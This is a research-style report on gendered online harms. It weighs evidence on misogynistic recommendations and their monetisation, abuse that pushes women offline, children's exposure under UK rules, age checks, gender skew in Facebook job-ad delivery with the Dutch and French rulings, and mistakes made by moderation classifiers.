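Interviews with users establish that some young men receive misogynistic material against their wishes, but not how many. Cynthia Miller-Idriss directs a research lab on extremism at American University in Washington. By November 2026, according to Tech and Social Cohesion, her team had mapped more than 100 million posts about gendered grievances and interviewed nearly 300 young people in the United States, Canada, Kenya and Jordan. Malik, a 22-year-old Canadian, said that however much he fought it, "the Andrew Tate manosphere was dominating my For You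 page". Tate is an influencer known for misogynistic videos. The work continues, and Equimundo, an American organisation that works with men on gender equality, describes a book in progress based on research with young men in five countries.

### Whether exposure changes attitudes

The evidence of exposure is much better than the evidence of its effects. *How the populist right profits from online misogyny* (Miller-Idriss, 2026) cites a 29-country survey in which 31 percent of men born between 1997 and 2012 agreed that a wife should always obey her husband, compared with 13 percent of men born between 1946 and 1964. In Britain, 23 percent of teachers surveyed in 2026 reported misogynistic abuse from a student, up from 17 percent in 2023.

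These figures are worrying, but they don't show that recommendations caused the attitudes. Young men who already resent women may watch more of this material, which leads the software to recommend more of it. Economic troubles or politics could also influence both their viewing and their beliefs. Miller-Idriss herself gives politicians a large share of the blame. She also reports that 42 percent of British parents had heard their sons make degrading, sexual or violent comments about women and girls that stemmed from what the boys had seen online. That is closer to a causal claim, but it relies on parents knowing where the comments came from.

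The evidence linking attitudes to violence has similar gaps. University of Melbourne researchers surveyed more than 3,400 Australians and found that hostility towards women was the strongest predictor of support for violent extremism among the factors they studied, according to Tech and Social Cohesion. This finding links one attitude to another but does not show where the hostility came from. *Conspiratorial misogyny and the radicalization continuum* (Montgomery, 2026) describes how male-supremacist ideology could lead through radicalisation to gender-based violence, but it is a conceptual paper and does not test this path.

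A convincing test would randomly assign some volunteers a feed with less misogynistic material and, months later, compare their attitudes with those of the other volunteers. Platforms could easily run one, since they already test small changes to their feeds this way.

Young men also do not necessarily believe whatever they watch. Reset Tech and Equimundo's *The Grift Economy* (2026) is highly critical of the influencers, but its introduction is optimistic about most young men's ability to watch critically. It also reports that three quarters of American men surveyed said the internet let them connect with like-minded people they would not otherwise meet.

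### What misogynistic content earns

Creators have a financial reason to make this material. YouTube pays them 55 percent of the advertising revenue from their videos, while the streaming service Kick pays 95 percent, according to Reset Tech and Equimundo. The Global Disinformation Index (2026), a non-profit, points out that payment by views strengthens the effect of the ranking, because content that holds attention gets both a larger audience and more money.

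Global Disinformation Index's *Monetising Hate* (October 2026) estimates how much advertising revenue hate speech earns on YouTube. It covers 100 English-language channels and videos from January to August and puts their revenue for the whole year at $13.3 million, of which YouTube would keep about $6 million. A single channel accounts for an estimated $2.2 million, about a sixth of the total.

Five large language models labelled 19,297 videos, and analysts checked 200 of them, about 1 percent, by hand. The definition of hate speech came from the Council of Europe and is broader than YouTube's, so YouTube's rules allow much of what the models flagged. Woods (2026), the organisation's own policy research director, gives these details in *Hate Speech Still Pays on YouTube. Regulators Should Follow the Money* and concedes that only YouTube can check the estimate against real data. The Independent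 quoted a reply that an earlier estimate of earnings from Tate's videos was "wildly inaccurate and overinflated" and that most of the channels earned nothing.

According to *Ad industry must stop funding hate, whistleblowers warn* (Breese, 2026), the $13.3 million estimate covers earnings from every kind of hate speech, not just misogyny, and the most lucrative videos target migrants, Muslims and Black communities.

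Two other studies look at misogyny specifically. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Banned But Not Gone* (2025) examined the 100 most-viewed videos of Tate on YouTube, where subscribers to his online course still post clips although the platform has banned him. The researchers judged that 58 of the videos broke YouTube's rules on hate speech, which is evidence of weak enforcement but does not show what the videos earned. In Brazil, NetLab UFRJ's *Learn How to Avoid 'That Type' of Woman* (2024) analysed 76,289 videos from 7,812 channels and found that misogynistic channels earned money from advertisements and paid memberships, among other sources.

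Advertising may be the smaller part of the business. Reset Tech and Equimundo describe a sequence in which influencers attract young men with advice on fitness or success, add grievance, and then sell them courses and memberships. Multiplying 155,000 students by $99 a month, they estimate that Tate's course platform, The Real World, takes in $184 million a year. The enrolment figure comes from Tate, who has reason to exaggerate it, but even a tenth of that revenue would be more than twice what all 100 channels in the YouTube study would receive from advertising. Creators also earn commission through referral codes, and GNET (2025) notes that they can keep selling through their own websites after a social media platform restricts them.

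People who want platforms to stop paying for hateful content disagree about why platforms still do it. An advertising executive quoted by Breese thinks the content makes them too much money. Woods considers this unlikely, because $6 million is tiny beside the $60 billion that YouTube took in from advertisements and subscriptions in 2025. He thinks platforms don't act because enforcement takes up staff time and upsets creators, while doing nothing has few consequences for the platforms. His explanation fits the numbers better. If he is right, a modest penalty or a reporting duty could change YouTube's behaviour, whereas the executive's explanation implies that the penalty would have to be much larger.

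### Women who post less or leave

Campaigners often say that abuse silences women. This can mean anything from hiding a profile to giving up a career, and the evidence is strongest for small changes. DSIT reports that in a UK survey by the End Violence Against Women Coalition and Glitch, a charity that campaigns against online abuse, 87.5 percent of women from ethnic minorities said they had changed their behaviour online because of abuse.

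Tech and Social Cohesion reports a recent study of 7,000 people in Australia, the United States and the UK, which found that 51 percent of victims of AI-generated sexual images had deleted social media accounts or changed their privacy settings. Because the figure combines these two responses, it does not show how many victims left a platform. It also covers victims in general, so it does not show whether women respond differently from men.

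DSIT gives no rate for how often abuse leads women to quit public roles or never seek them, and relies on interviews and earlier studies. One interviewee said it is "hard to quantify the loss" of women who leave after seeing what happens to others. A survey of politicians will miss a woman who decided not to stand for election because of the abuse she saw other candidates receive. Women in office also leave for other reasons, such as losing their seats, and a woman with several reasons may not know how much the abuse mattered.

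Together, the surveys support the claim that many women limit what they do online because of abuse. They do not show how much less women post because of it, or whether it drives women out of public life faster than men. Platforms could answer the first question by comparing how often women and men post in the months before and after a pile-on. But the World Wide Web Foundation told DSIT's researchers that platforms have no independently verifiable data on online harms against women, and platforms reportedly collect little or no data on abuse broken down by sex.

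## How services designed for adults affect children, and girls in particular

Unlike women, children can't work for the companies that design online services, so adults decide how children's messages, feeds and privacy settings work. A service is in effect designed for adults when its default settings suit only people who can judge a stranger's motives, understand a contract and decide when to stop scrolling.

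Ofcom's *Children's online experiences research report* (2026) found that 90 percent of British children aged 8 to 12 use at least one service with a minimum age of 13 or more, most often YouTube, WhatsApp or TikTok. The figure overstates how many children break the age rules, because YouTube lets younger children watch through supervised accounts and Ofcom could not tell which children did so.

### Adult assumptions in ordinary features

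*Ofcom* (2025), the British children's rights charity 5Rights Foundation's response to draft guidance, draws on interviews with designers. The designers described three main business goals: maximising how many people a service reaches, how long they spend on it and how much they do there. Public profiles and open messaging serve the first goal, but they expose a 13-year-old to the same strangers as an adult.

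For *Targeting girls online*, the child protection charity NSPCC and PA Consulting invented a 14-year-old girl and used fake adult accounts to see whether adults could find and contact her on different platforms. This is an abusability test of the kind described above, but it had no matching fictional boy for comparison.

With an endless feed, the user has to decide when to stop. Ofcom's *From apps to AI search* (2025) reports that 15 to 24 percent of the time children aged 8 to 14 spend on YouTube, Snapchat, TikTok and WhatsApp falls between 9 p.m. and 5 a.m., depending on the service. More than a third of children aged 8 to 17 told Ofcom that their screen time was too high.

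Online services treat a tap on "accept" as informed consent. British law lets children give this consent from age 13, although few adults could explain what they have agreed to. 5Rights cites testimony to the US Senate by Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook employee, who suggested that advertisers might see a girl's deletion of a selfie as a good time to sell her beauty products. Meta disputed her testimony, which does not by itself establish how common such targeting was.

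### What girls and boys report

Girls and boys are about equally likely to have bad experiences online, but not always the same ones. Internet Matters (2026), a British charity, surveyed 1,000 children aged 9 to 16. According to ESCB's *Internet Matters Report* (2026), 69 percent of girls and 66 percent of boys reported at least one negative experience. Strangers had contacted 31 percent of girls and 23 percent of boys, and 18 percent of girls and 14 percent of boys had received abusive messages from people they knew. If about half the children were girls, chance could easily explain the three-point gap in negative experiences overall and might explain the four-point gap in abusive messages, but it probably doesn't explain the eight-point gap in contact from strangers.

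Contact also becomes more common with age. In a separate survey by the charity, strangers had contacted one in four girls overall and one in three aged 15 to 17, according to Educate Magazine's *Internet Matters pushes for mandatory online safety standards for women and girls*.

In Ofcom's survey of 1,625 children aged 11 to 17, conducted in November and December 2025, 73 percent had seen at least one type of harmful content in the previous four weeks. Boys were more likely than girls to have seen pornography (13 percent against 9), while girls were more likely to have seen content that stigmatises people's bodies (44 percent against 38). Ofcom found no other clear difference by sex in the types of content seen. In a pilot with 190 primary-school pupils, boys were more likely than girls to have seen harmful content (72 percent against 56), but Ofcom treats that result as only indicative.

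Revealing Reality (2025), a research company, found a wider difference. In its survey, 37 percent of children had seen high-risk content about suicide, self-harm, depression or eating disorders in the previous week, and girls were more likely to have seen it. The two surveys used different categories and periods, so their results don't directly contradict each other.

Similar exposure can still affect girls and boys differently. In a survey by the charity Plan International UK, 32 percent of girls and 23 percent of boys said online content had stopped them acting, dressing or behaving as they wanted, according to Hits Radio's *Online feeds telling young people ‘how they should look and behave’*. The charity also ran six test accounts on TikTok, whose feeds became "clearly gendered" within 20 minutes. TikTok showed unrealistic beauty standards to the accounts posing as girls and misogynistic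 material to those posing as boys. The test shows that this can happen, but six accounts are too few to estimate how often.

Other differences between children may matter more than sex. The EU Kids Online survey covered 28,465 children aged 10 to 16 in 19 countries, and *Was bedeutet es heute wirklich, mit dem Internet aufzuwachsen?* (Lampert and O’Neill, 2026) stresses that family background affects both the risks children face and the opportunities they get.

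### Whether the new British duties have helped

Since July 2025, the UK's Online Safety Act has required services to protect children from harmful content. Ofcom told Parliament in October 2026 that it had found no significant change in the share of children who saw such content during the first nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Ofcom Finds No Significant Change in UK Children's Exposure to Harmful Content* (2026). That share could stay the same even if each child saw harmful content less often.

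The Youth Endowment Fund's *Violence and social media* (2026) surveyed nearly 10,000 teenagers in England and Wales and found that the share who had seen violent content on social media fell from 70 to 61 percent in a year. The share who had seen sexually violent content fell from 25 to 19 percent. These declines are compatible with Ofcom's total, which covers many other kinds of content. Exposure to bullying content, for example, rose from 58 to 62 percent in Ofcom's survey.

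*One year of the Protection of Children Codes* (Lai, 2026) also reports some evidence of positive change for children. Lai's November 2026 piece on girls for Internet Matters, *Is the online world getting safer for girls?*, gives misogyny and online services themselves as reasons why harm continues.

Ofcom has recommended adding body stigma and depression content to the "priority" content from which services must protect children. The rule would not distinguish between girls and boys, but it would help girls slightly more because they see more body stigma content. It is difficult to decide what the rule should cover. Ofcom's definition includes content that romanticises "hopelessness or despair". Baker (2026), posting for the Open Rights Group, objected by putting a mock Ofcom notice over Henry Wallis's painting of the dead poet Thomas Chatterton.

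### Chatbots as companions

Companion chatbots are a newer example of the problem with services designed for adults, since a child may not treat a friendly, always available program as software. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) reports that eight in 10 children use chatbots, compared with two thirds of adults, and that both groups turn to them for companionship. In May, Ofcom had put AI use among children aged 8 to 17 at 56 percent. Use has probably grown, but a change in the question or the age group could explain part of the increase.

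Few of the children who use AI use it as a friend. In Ofcom's May figures, 11 percent of the children who used AI had used it as someone to talk to or "as a friend". Internet Matters' *Me Myself AI* (2025) found that 23 percent of children who used chatbots had asked for advice, on topics from clothes to mental health, and 15 percent would rather talk to a chatbot than to a real person.

These figures describe use, some of which may be helpful, such as practicing for a difficult conversation with a friend. They cover children as a whole, so they don't show whether companion chatbots affect girls and boys differently.

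### Sexual extortion of boys

In financial sexual extortion, an offender typically poses as a girl, persuades a boy to send a nude picture and then threatens to send it to his family and friends unless he pays. Open messaging lets the offender reach him, and a visible friends list makes the threat credible.

In an April 2024 alert, Britain's National Crime Agency reported that boys and men made up 91 percent of victims in the UK sexual extortion cases handled by the Internet Watch Foundation in 2023. The foundation works to remove child sexual abuse images from the internet. In the United States, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children received 26,718 reports of financial sexual extortion in 2023, up from 10,731 the year before. The FBI linked at least 20 suicides to such extortion between October 2021 and March 2023.

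Reports are an imperfect measure of how common the crime is, because some victims may be too ashamed to report it and publicity encourages others to do so. But under-reporting by girls would have to be extreme to produce a ratio of ten to one. Girls face other forms of sexual exploitation more often, and they appear in the great majority of the child sexual abuse images that the foundation finds. Offenders who extort girls often want more pictures rather than money.

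Financial extortion therefore fits the definition of technology-facilitated gender-based violence used above, although its main victims are boys. A rule that protected only girls would miss most victims. Hiding friends lists and limiting messages from strangers would protect both sexes, and these rules can be gender-neutral. The risk assessment behind them still needs figures broken down by sex. For example, a warning about older men who ask for pictures would not prepare a boy for a message from someone posing as a girl his own age.

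Older teenagers are the most likely to report sexually coerced extortion (Internet Watch Foundation, 2026), so protections that end at 16 would leave out many victims.

### Social media and girls' mental health

Depression and anxiety among teenage girls rose in several rich countries during the 2010s, as smartphones and social media spread. The psychologists Jean Twenge and Jonathan Haidt think social media caused much of the rise. Other researchers, including Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski, consider the evidence too weak for that conclusion.

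Researchers disagree about how strongly social media use is linked to girls' mental health, partly because they measure different things. In *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (2019), Orben and Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that technology use explained at most 0.4 percent of the variation in their well-being. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. But they grouped social media with activities such as watching television, and analysed girls and boys together. Twenge, Haidt and colleagues reanalysed the surveys in 2022 and found associations of roughly 0.1 to 0.2 between social media use and poor mental health in girls, or about 1 to 4 percent of the variation. Neither result establishes causation.

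*Windows of developmental sensitivity to social media* (Orben and colleagues, 2022) used data that followed 17,409 people aged 10 to 21 over time. Heavier social media use predicted lower life satisfaction a year later among girls aged 11 to 13, boys aged 14 to 15, and both sexes at 19. Lower life satisfaction also predicted heavier use, so the influence may run both ways.

Better evidence on cause comes mostly from adults. In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), Braghieri, Levy and Makarin used the staggered arrival of Facebook at American colleges after 2004 to estimate that it worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. That is a little over one point on a scale like IQ, where a standard deviation is 15 points. In an experiment by Allcott and colleagues (2025), adults who left Instagram for six weeks felt better by 0.041 standard deviations, or about 0.6 points on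 the same scale. The improvement appeared to come mainly from women under 25.

Haidt argues that such experiments underestimate the harm, because someone who quits alone still has friends who organise their social lives online. A trial in which whole schools or year groups quit together would test this. Girls are also more likely to report benefits. In Ofcom's 2025 research, 71 percent of girls aged 13 to 17 said being online was good for friendships, compared with 60 percent of boys the same age.

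The evidence is consistent with social media causing a small average harm to girls, perhaps larger in early adolescence and for those who are already vulnerable. It does not establish that social media caused most of the rise in depression. Features such as late-night notifications may be worth changing anyway, since little would be lost by doing so.

### The Children's Code

UK law already requires one group-specific assessment, for children. The Data Protection Act 2018 required the Information Commissioner, the UK's data regulator, to write an age-appropriate design code, usually called the Children's Code. Companies had to follow it from September 2021. It covers online services that under-18s are likely to use, including those aimed at adults.

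The code has 15 standards. Among other things, a service should give children high privacy settings by default, switch off location tracking and avoid design tricks that lead them to give away more data. It must also carry out a data protection impact assessment before launch. In the assessment, the company describes what data it will collect and why, works out which ages are likely to use the service, identifies the risks to children and records how it will reduce them. It should normally also consult children or their parents.

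Breaking the code is not an offence in itself, but the regulator and the courts must take the code into account when they apply data protection law. Fines under that law can reach £17.5 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

A child rights impact assessment is broader than the assessment the Children's Code requires. It covers how a decision would affect all of children's rights under the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, including rights to information and play as well as privacy. In 2021 the UN committee that oversees the convention urged governments to make companies carry out these assessments and publish them. Scotland passed a law in 2024 that requires ministers to assess their own bills this way. The Children's Code refers to the convention, but it attached its assessment to a data protection duty that companies already had, which made the assessment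 easier to enforce but narrower than the committee wanted.

California copied the approach in 2022, but its version required companies to assess whether their services could expose children to harmful content. In 2024 a federal appeals court kept that requirement on hold because it probably violated the right to free speech. An assessment limited to data and default settings would be easier to defend in a US court.

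### What companies changed

Several large services changed their settings shortly before the code took full effect. In January 2021, TikTok made the accounts of 13- to 15-year-olds private by default. Instagram did the same for new users under 16 that July. In August, YouTube announced that it would turn off autoplay and make uploads private by default for users aged 13 to 17.

Wood's *Impact of regulation on children's digital lives* (2024), published by a research centre at the London School of Economics, counted 128 changes to children's safety and privacy at Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap between 2017 and 2024. The most changes, 42, came in 2021, the year companies had to start complying with the UK's Age Appropriate Design Code. The timing suggests that the code mattered, but other governments were preparing rules in the same years, and companies rarely named a particular law as their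 reason. The count also relies largely on the companies' own announcements, which are a good record of changes to settings but provide little evidence that children became safer.

Ofcom obtained further promises in 2026. Snap agreed to block adult strangers from contacting British children by default, according to BBC Newsround. BBC's *TikTok and YouTube 'not safe enough' for kids, says Ofcom* reports that Instagram will hide teenagers' connection lists by default, which should make extortion harder. But TikTok and YouTube did not commit to any significant changes to their feeds, according to STV News' *Some big tech 'still failing to take action on children's safety'* (2026). Feeds are the most common route to harmful content. Of the children who had seen such content, 35 percent said they came across it in their feeds, and 1 percent had searched for it.

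### Age checks and the EU proposals

A service can give children safer settings only if it knows which users are children. Some services estimate age from a live image of the user's face, and others ask for an identity document or infer age from behaviour. Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* counted more than 69 million age checks on 32 services in the second half of 2025 and found little sign of children getting around them. In its survey of children, 16 percent said they could evade a check and 5 percent said they had.

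Governments want to rely much more on age checks. The UK is preparing to ban under-16s from social media. Ofcom's *Use of Age Assurance Report 2026* (2026) argues that inferring age from behaviour cannot enforce the ban, because it works only after a child has joined and used the service for a while. The Internet Watch Foundation worries about making age limits the main remedy.

The EU is discussing two further measures, the proposed KIDS Act and the Digital Fairness Act, neither of which is in force. The Digital Fairness Act would be a consumer law, and the European Commission consulted on it in 2025. It could restrict addictive design and manipulative screens for adults as well as children, so those rules would not depend on knowing a user's age. For now, Commission guidelines issued in July 2025 under the EU's existing platform law recommend that minors' accounts be private by default.

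The main objection to age checks is that services must check adults to identify children, which creates new stores of sensitive data. In October 2025, the chat service Discord announced that a breach at a contractor might have exposed the identity documents of about 70,000 users, some of whom had submitted them to prove their age. The Commission has developed an app that can confirm a person is over 18 without revealing their name or date of birth. The app would reduce this risk but could still exclude people without a suitable phone or document.

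Estimating age from a face avoids the need for documents, but when the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested six such systems in 2024, it found that error rates were almost always higher for female faces. Girls may therefore be more likely than boys to get the wrong settings, and young women more likely than young men to have to prove their age in another way.

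## How automated advertising and moderation treat women and men

Platforms use software to estimate their users' ages. They also use it to choose who sees a job advertisement and to help decide which posts and pictures stay up, and these two uses affect adults at least as much as children. Researchers know more about the advertising software because anyone can buy an advertisement and then see in the platform's statistics who received it.

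### How a job advertisement finds its audience

An employer who advertises on Facebook writes the text, picks a picture, sets a budget and chooses a target audience, such as all adults in Rotterdam. The employer also chooses a goal, for example as many clicks as possible. Whenever someone in the target audience opens Facebook and there is room for an advertisement, the platform holds an auction among all the advertisements that could appear there. It usually bids on the employer's behalf. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that decides the winner:

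total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that this user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click. The quality score rates the advertisement's content.

Suppose a garage advertises for a mechanic, bids $2 per click and does not target either sex. The software predicts that a man has a 3 percent chance of clicking and a woman 2 percent, perhaps because more men clicked on similar advertisements in the past. The quality score adds one cent for everybody. Showing the advertisement to a man is worth 2 × 0.03 + 0.01 = $0.07, and showing it to a woman 2 × 0.02 + 0.01 = $0.05.

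Suppose that 1,000 men and 1,000 women are online. The strongest rival advertisement is worth less than seven cents for 400 of the men and less than five cents for 100 of the women, so the garage reaches an audience that is 80 percent male. The software predicted that men were one and a half times as likely to click, but they were four times as likely to see the job. Women who never see the advertisement can't click on it, so the system collects little data on which of them would have been interested.

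Competition from other advertisers can produce a similar result even when the software's predictions are the same for women and men. If the garage's advertisement is worth seven cents whoever sees it, but cosmetics companies pay more to reach women, the garage might win the auctions for 400 men and only 200 women. Correcting the software's predictions about women and cars would not help in that case.

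### What the early audits established

In an early study, published in 2019, Lambrecht and Tucker advertised careers in science and technology to both sexes. More men than women saw the advertisement, although women who saw it were more likely to click. The researchers suspected that fewer women saw it because they were more expensive to reach.

In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) ran the same advertisement with daily budgets from $1 to $50. The audience was more than 55 percent male at very low budgets and less than 45 percent male at high ones. A small employer may therefore have a smaller share of women in its audience than a large one with an identical advertisement.

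An advertisement's content mattered much more. With the same targeting, an advertisement about bodybuilding could reach an audience that was over 80 percent male, and one about cosmetics an audience over 90 percent female. The picture alone could account for most of this difference. The researchers also made pictures more than 98 percent transparent, so that people saw only a white square but software could still read the image. Facebook delivered the "male" and "female" versions differently even then. Users couldn't react to pictures they couldn't see, so the software must have classified the images itself.

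The team then advertised real jobs. Advertisements for lumber industry jobs reached an audience that was 90 percent male, while those for supermarket cashier jobs reached one that was 85 percent female. Ali and colleagues caution that their figures describe only their own advertisements, not job advertising on Facebook in general.

A platform could answer that more men than women are qualified to cut timber. This would be a serious defence, because US law lets employers consider genuine job qualifications. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, designed a test that controls for qualifications. They advertised pairs of jobs that need the same skills, at companies with different shares of women, to the same audience at the same time. They ran each pair on three separate audiences. If the platform considers only qualifications,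 both advertisements should reach about the same mix of women and men.

| Job | Employer where women are rarer | Employer where women are more common | Facebook trials with a significant gap | LinkedIn trials with a significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's | Instacart | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Software engineer | Nvidia | Netflix | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive | Reeds Jewelers | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

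On Facebook, the gender gap in who saw the ads always matched the existing workforce. For example, more women saw the Netflix job than the Nvidia job, although the same engineers could presumably do either. The one exception on LinkedIn was barely statistically significant.

These results are strong evidence against Facebook as it worked in February 2021, but weaker evidence in LinkedIn's favour. LinkedIn does not report the gender of the people who see an advertisement, so the researchers inferred it from their county, and LinkedIn withheld the county for roughly a third or more of recipients. The test also compares two advertisements only with each other, so a platform would pass if it sent every driver job mostly to men, whether at Domino's or Instacart.

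The employer's choice of goal explains part of the gap. When the researchers asked Facebook to reach as many people as possible, instead of those most likely to apply, the gaps narrowed but remained significant in at least two of the three trials for each job. An employer that wants a balanced audience should probably choose the broader goal, but this would not fully close the gap.

### The Dutch and French decisions

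The European cases grew out of simpler tests by the campaign group Global Witness. In Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi* (2026), Berty Bannor of the Dutch women's rights group Bureau Clara Wichmann explains that Global Witness took real vacancies from the job site Indeed and advertised them on Facebook with gender-neutral pictures and wording. In the test behind its British complaint, Global Witness found that men made up 96 percent of the people who saw a mechanic job and 75 percent of those who saw a pilot job. Women made up 95 percent of those who saw a nursery nurse job and 77 percent of those who saw a psychologist job.

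Further tests in 2022 and 2023 covered several countries, including France and the Netherlands. Men made up 90.9 percent of the audience for ads for typically male jobs, and women made up 78.6 percent of the audience for ads for typically female jobs, according to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*. The tests did not control for qualifications, so they don't measure how much of the skew remains among qualified people.

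In 2023, Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann took the findings to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which assesses complaints under Dutch equal treatment law. Prakken d'Oliveira, the complainants' law firm, summarises the Institute's decision of 18 February 2025. The Institute reasoned that offering job advertisements on Facebook is a service, so the law forbids Meta Ireland, which runs Facebook's advertising in Europe, to discriminate in providing it. It found that the tests were enough to create a presumption of indirect discrimination, which Meta then had to rebut. The complainants did not have to explain how the software worked, which they could hardly have done from outside.

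Meta did not rebut the presumption. It acknowledged that its algorithm can use a user's gender as one of its data points and did not refute that this can promote stereotyping. The institute held that Meta has a duty of care to monitor how much its algorithm stereotypes people and to counteract that stereotyping, and that Meta had not shown that it did so.

Meta declined to comment on the decision. In an earlier statement quoted by Dotto, the company said it does not let employers target job advertisements by gender. But the complaint concerned what Facebook does after the employer has chosen an audience, and the tests had found a skew without any gender targeting. The decision is not legally binding, but experts told CNN that a court would have to consider it if the case went further. A Dutch lawyer thought it could also lead to fines from the data protection regulator or orders to change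 particular algorithms.

France's Défenseur des droits, or Defender of Rights, reached a similar conclusion on 10 October 2025, after a complaint by Global Witness and two French organisations, Fondation des Femmes and Femmes Ingénieures. According to HRD's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory*, the decision found that Facebook's system "treats users of the Facebook platform differently because of their gender" and called this indirect discrimination. The wording is a little odd, since treating people differently because of their gender sounds more like direct discrimination, which is much harder to justify in court.

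The Defender recommended that Meta Ireland and Facebook France make job advertising non-discriminatory, and gave them three months to report what they had done. NDTV quoted a Meta spokesperson as saying, "We disagree with this decision and are assessing our options." Like the Dutch decision, this one pressures Meta but does not directly force it to change its software.

These audits, like the Carnegie Mellon experiment on Google's advertisements, did not measure whether anyone missed out on a job because they didn't see an advertisement, and neither decision required proof of that. Someone who doesn't see a vacancy on Facebook may find it elsewhere, and an employer with plenty of applicants may not notice who didn't apply.

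### Whether the American remedy works

In June 2022, Meta settled a US Justice Department case about housing advertisements and agreed to build a technical fix, the Variance Reduction System. It paid a penalty of $115,054, which the department said was the legal maximum at the time. Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit advertisements. Court oversight was due to run until 27 June 2026.

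For each advertisement, the system compares the share of women among its views with the share of women among all advertising views by people in the target audience over the past 30 days. The difference is the "variance". The garage in the example above had equal numbers of women and men available but an audience that was 20 percent female, so its variance would be 30 percent if each person saw the advertisement once. The system then raises or lowers the bid for different users to reduce the variance. Meta had to keep the gender variance at or below 10 percent for 91.7 percent of housing advertisements with at least 1,000 views.

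Lower variance does not always mean that more women hear about a job. If the system cut the garage's bid for men until only 100 of them saw the advertisement, the variance would fall from 30 percent to zero without the advertisement reaching any more women. The measure also counts views rather than people, so showing an advertisement once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as equal.

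In 2025, Imana and colleagues published the first independent test of the system. They ran 36 pairs of otherwise identical advertisements, one with the system on and one with it off, for products and services such as hair care, golf and university courses. The system clearly reduced racial variance. Without the system, gender variance was already below 5 percent in 15 of 18 pairs, which left little to correct. Across all pairs, the system reduced the average number of people reached by 9.8 percent and raised the cost of reaching them by 12 percent.

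None of these advertisements was for a job, so the study does not show whether the system would have fixed the skew that Ali and colleagues found, but one test gives reason for doubt. When the researchers labelled a hair-product advertisement as housing, 43 to 44 percent of its views went to Black users. When they labelled it as employment or credit, 55 to 60 percent did, close to the result with no correction. The test measured race and used only one product, but it suggests that Meta applied its voluntary commitment less strictly than its legal one.

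Alternatively, the advertiser or the platform can split the budget, setting aside separate amounts for women and men so that ads shown to one group can't use up the money meant for the other. In the same study, split budgets reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, and cost less. *Into the Unknown* (2026) points out that Meta's system works only on Meta's own platforms, whereas an advertiser could in principle split a budget anywhere. But Meta bans targeting job ads by gender. The ban prevents employers from excluding women, but it also prevents them from buying separate campaigns for women and men to make sure women are reached, so Meta would have to split the budget itself.

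### What moderation software removes by mistake

A moderation classifier is software that scores each post on how likely it is to break a rule. If the score is above some threshold, the platform removes the post, shows it to fewer people or sends it to a human reviewer. The classifier can flag posts that break no rule and miss posts that do, and both mistakes can hurt women.

In October 2020, Instagram's software removed a Brazilian user's post about the symptoms of breast cancer because some of its pictures showed nipples. Instagram's rules allowed such pictures for breast cancer awareness, but the software failed to recognise the words "breast cancer" in Portuguese. Meta restored the post after its Oversight Board, an outside body that reviews such decisions, took up the case. The board ruled in January 2021 that the removal was wrong and criticised the lack of human oversight.

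For a 2022 report, the Center for Intimacy Justice, an American campaign group, surveyed 60 businesses that sell women's health products. All of them said Facebook had rejected at least one of their advertisements, and half said it had suspended their accounts. The report contrasted these rejections with advertisements for men's sexual health that Facebook had approved. Firms with a grievance are more likely to answer such a survey, so these businesses may not be typical. A better test would submit matching advertisements for women's and men's products and count how often the platform rejects each.

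For a 2023 Guardian investigation, Gianluca Mauro and Hilke Schellmann tested commercial tools that rate how "racy" an image is. Microsoft's tool gave a photograph of Mauro, bare-chested in long trousers, a score below 22 percent. The score rose to 97 percent when he put on a bra, and to 99 percent when the bra was hanging beside him. The software seems to have reacted to the bra rather than his body, but a filter that treats bras as sexual will mostly affect women. A test on one man can't show how large the effect is across millions of pictures.

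Text classifiers can make a similar mistake. In 2017, users found that Perspective, a Google tool that scores comments for rudeness, rated "I am a man" as 20 percent likely to be toxic and "I am a gay black woman" as 87 percent. The second sentence also mentions race and sexuality, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of gender. The software probably learned to associate words for certain groups with abuse because those words often appear in abusive comments.

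### What it misses

In *Hidden Hate* (2022), the Center for Countering Digital Hate examined private messages that strangers sent to well-known women on Instagram. The researchers reported abusive accounts through Instagram's tools, and Instagram failed to act on about nine in ten of them. The study covered only five women, whose prominence made them unusual targets. It also tested the whole reporting process, including any human reviewers, so automated moderation may not have been responsible for every failure.

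Gendered abuse is difficult to detect because it often contains no offensive word. "Get back in the kitchen" is hostile as a comment on a female politician's speech, though it would be harmless between two cooks. Classifiers also need many labelled examples, and far fewer exist in Swahili than in English. In October 2026, Meedan, a non-profit that develops technology for fact-checkers, reported a test in which detection of relevant Swahili examples rose from 54 to 75 percent, which still left a quarter undetected.

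More detection does not always help users. 7amleh, a Palestinian digital rights organisation, collected about 500 reports of deleted posts, restricted accounts and similar problems during two weeks of May 2021. Users submitted these reports themselves, so they can't be used to calculate an error rate. A 2022 review that Meta commissioned from the consultancy BSR found that the company had removed too much Arabic content compared with Hebrew, partly because it had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew. Arabic dialects also differ greatly, and reviewers did not always know the one they were judging. These findings concern Arabic posts in general, but a filter for abuse of women would have the same difficulty with dialects.

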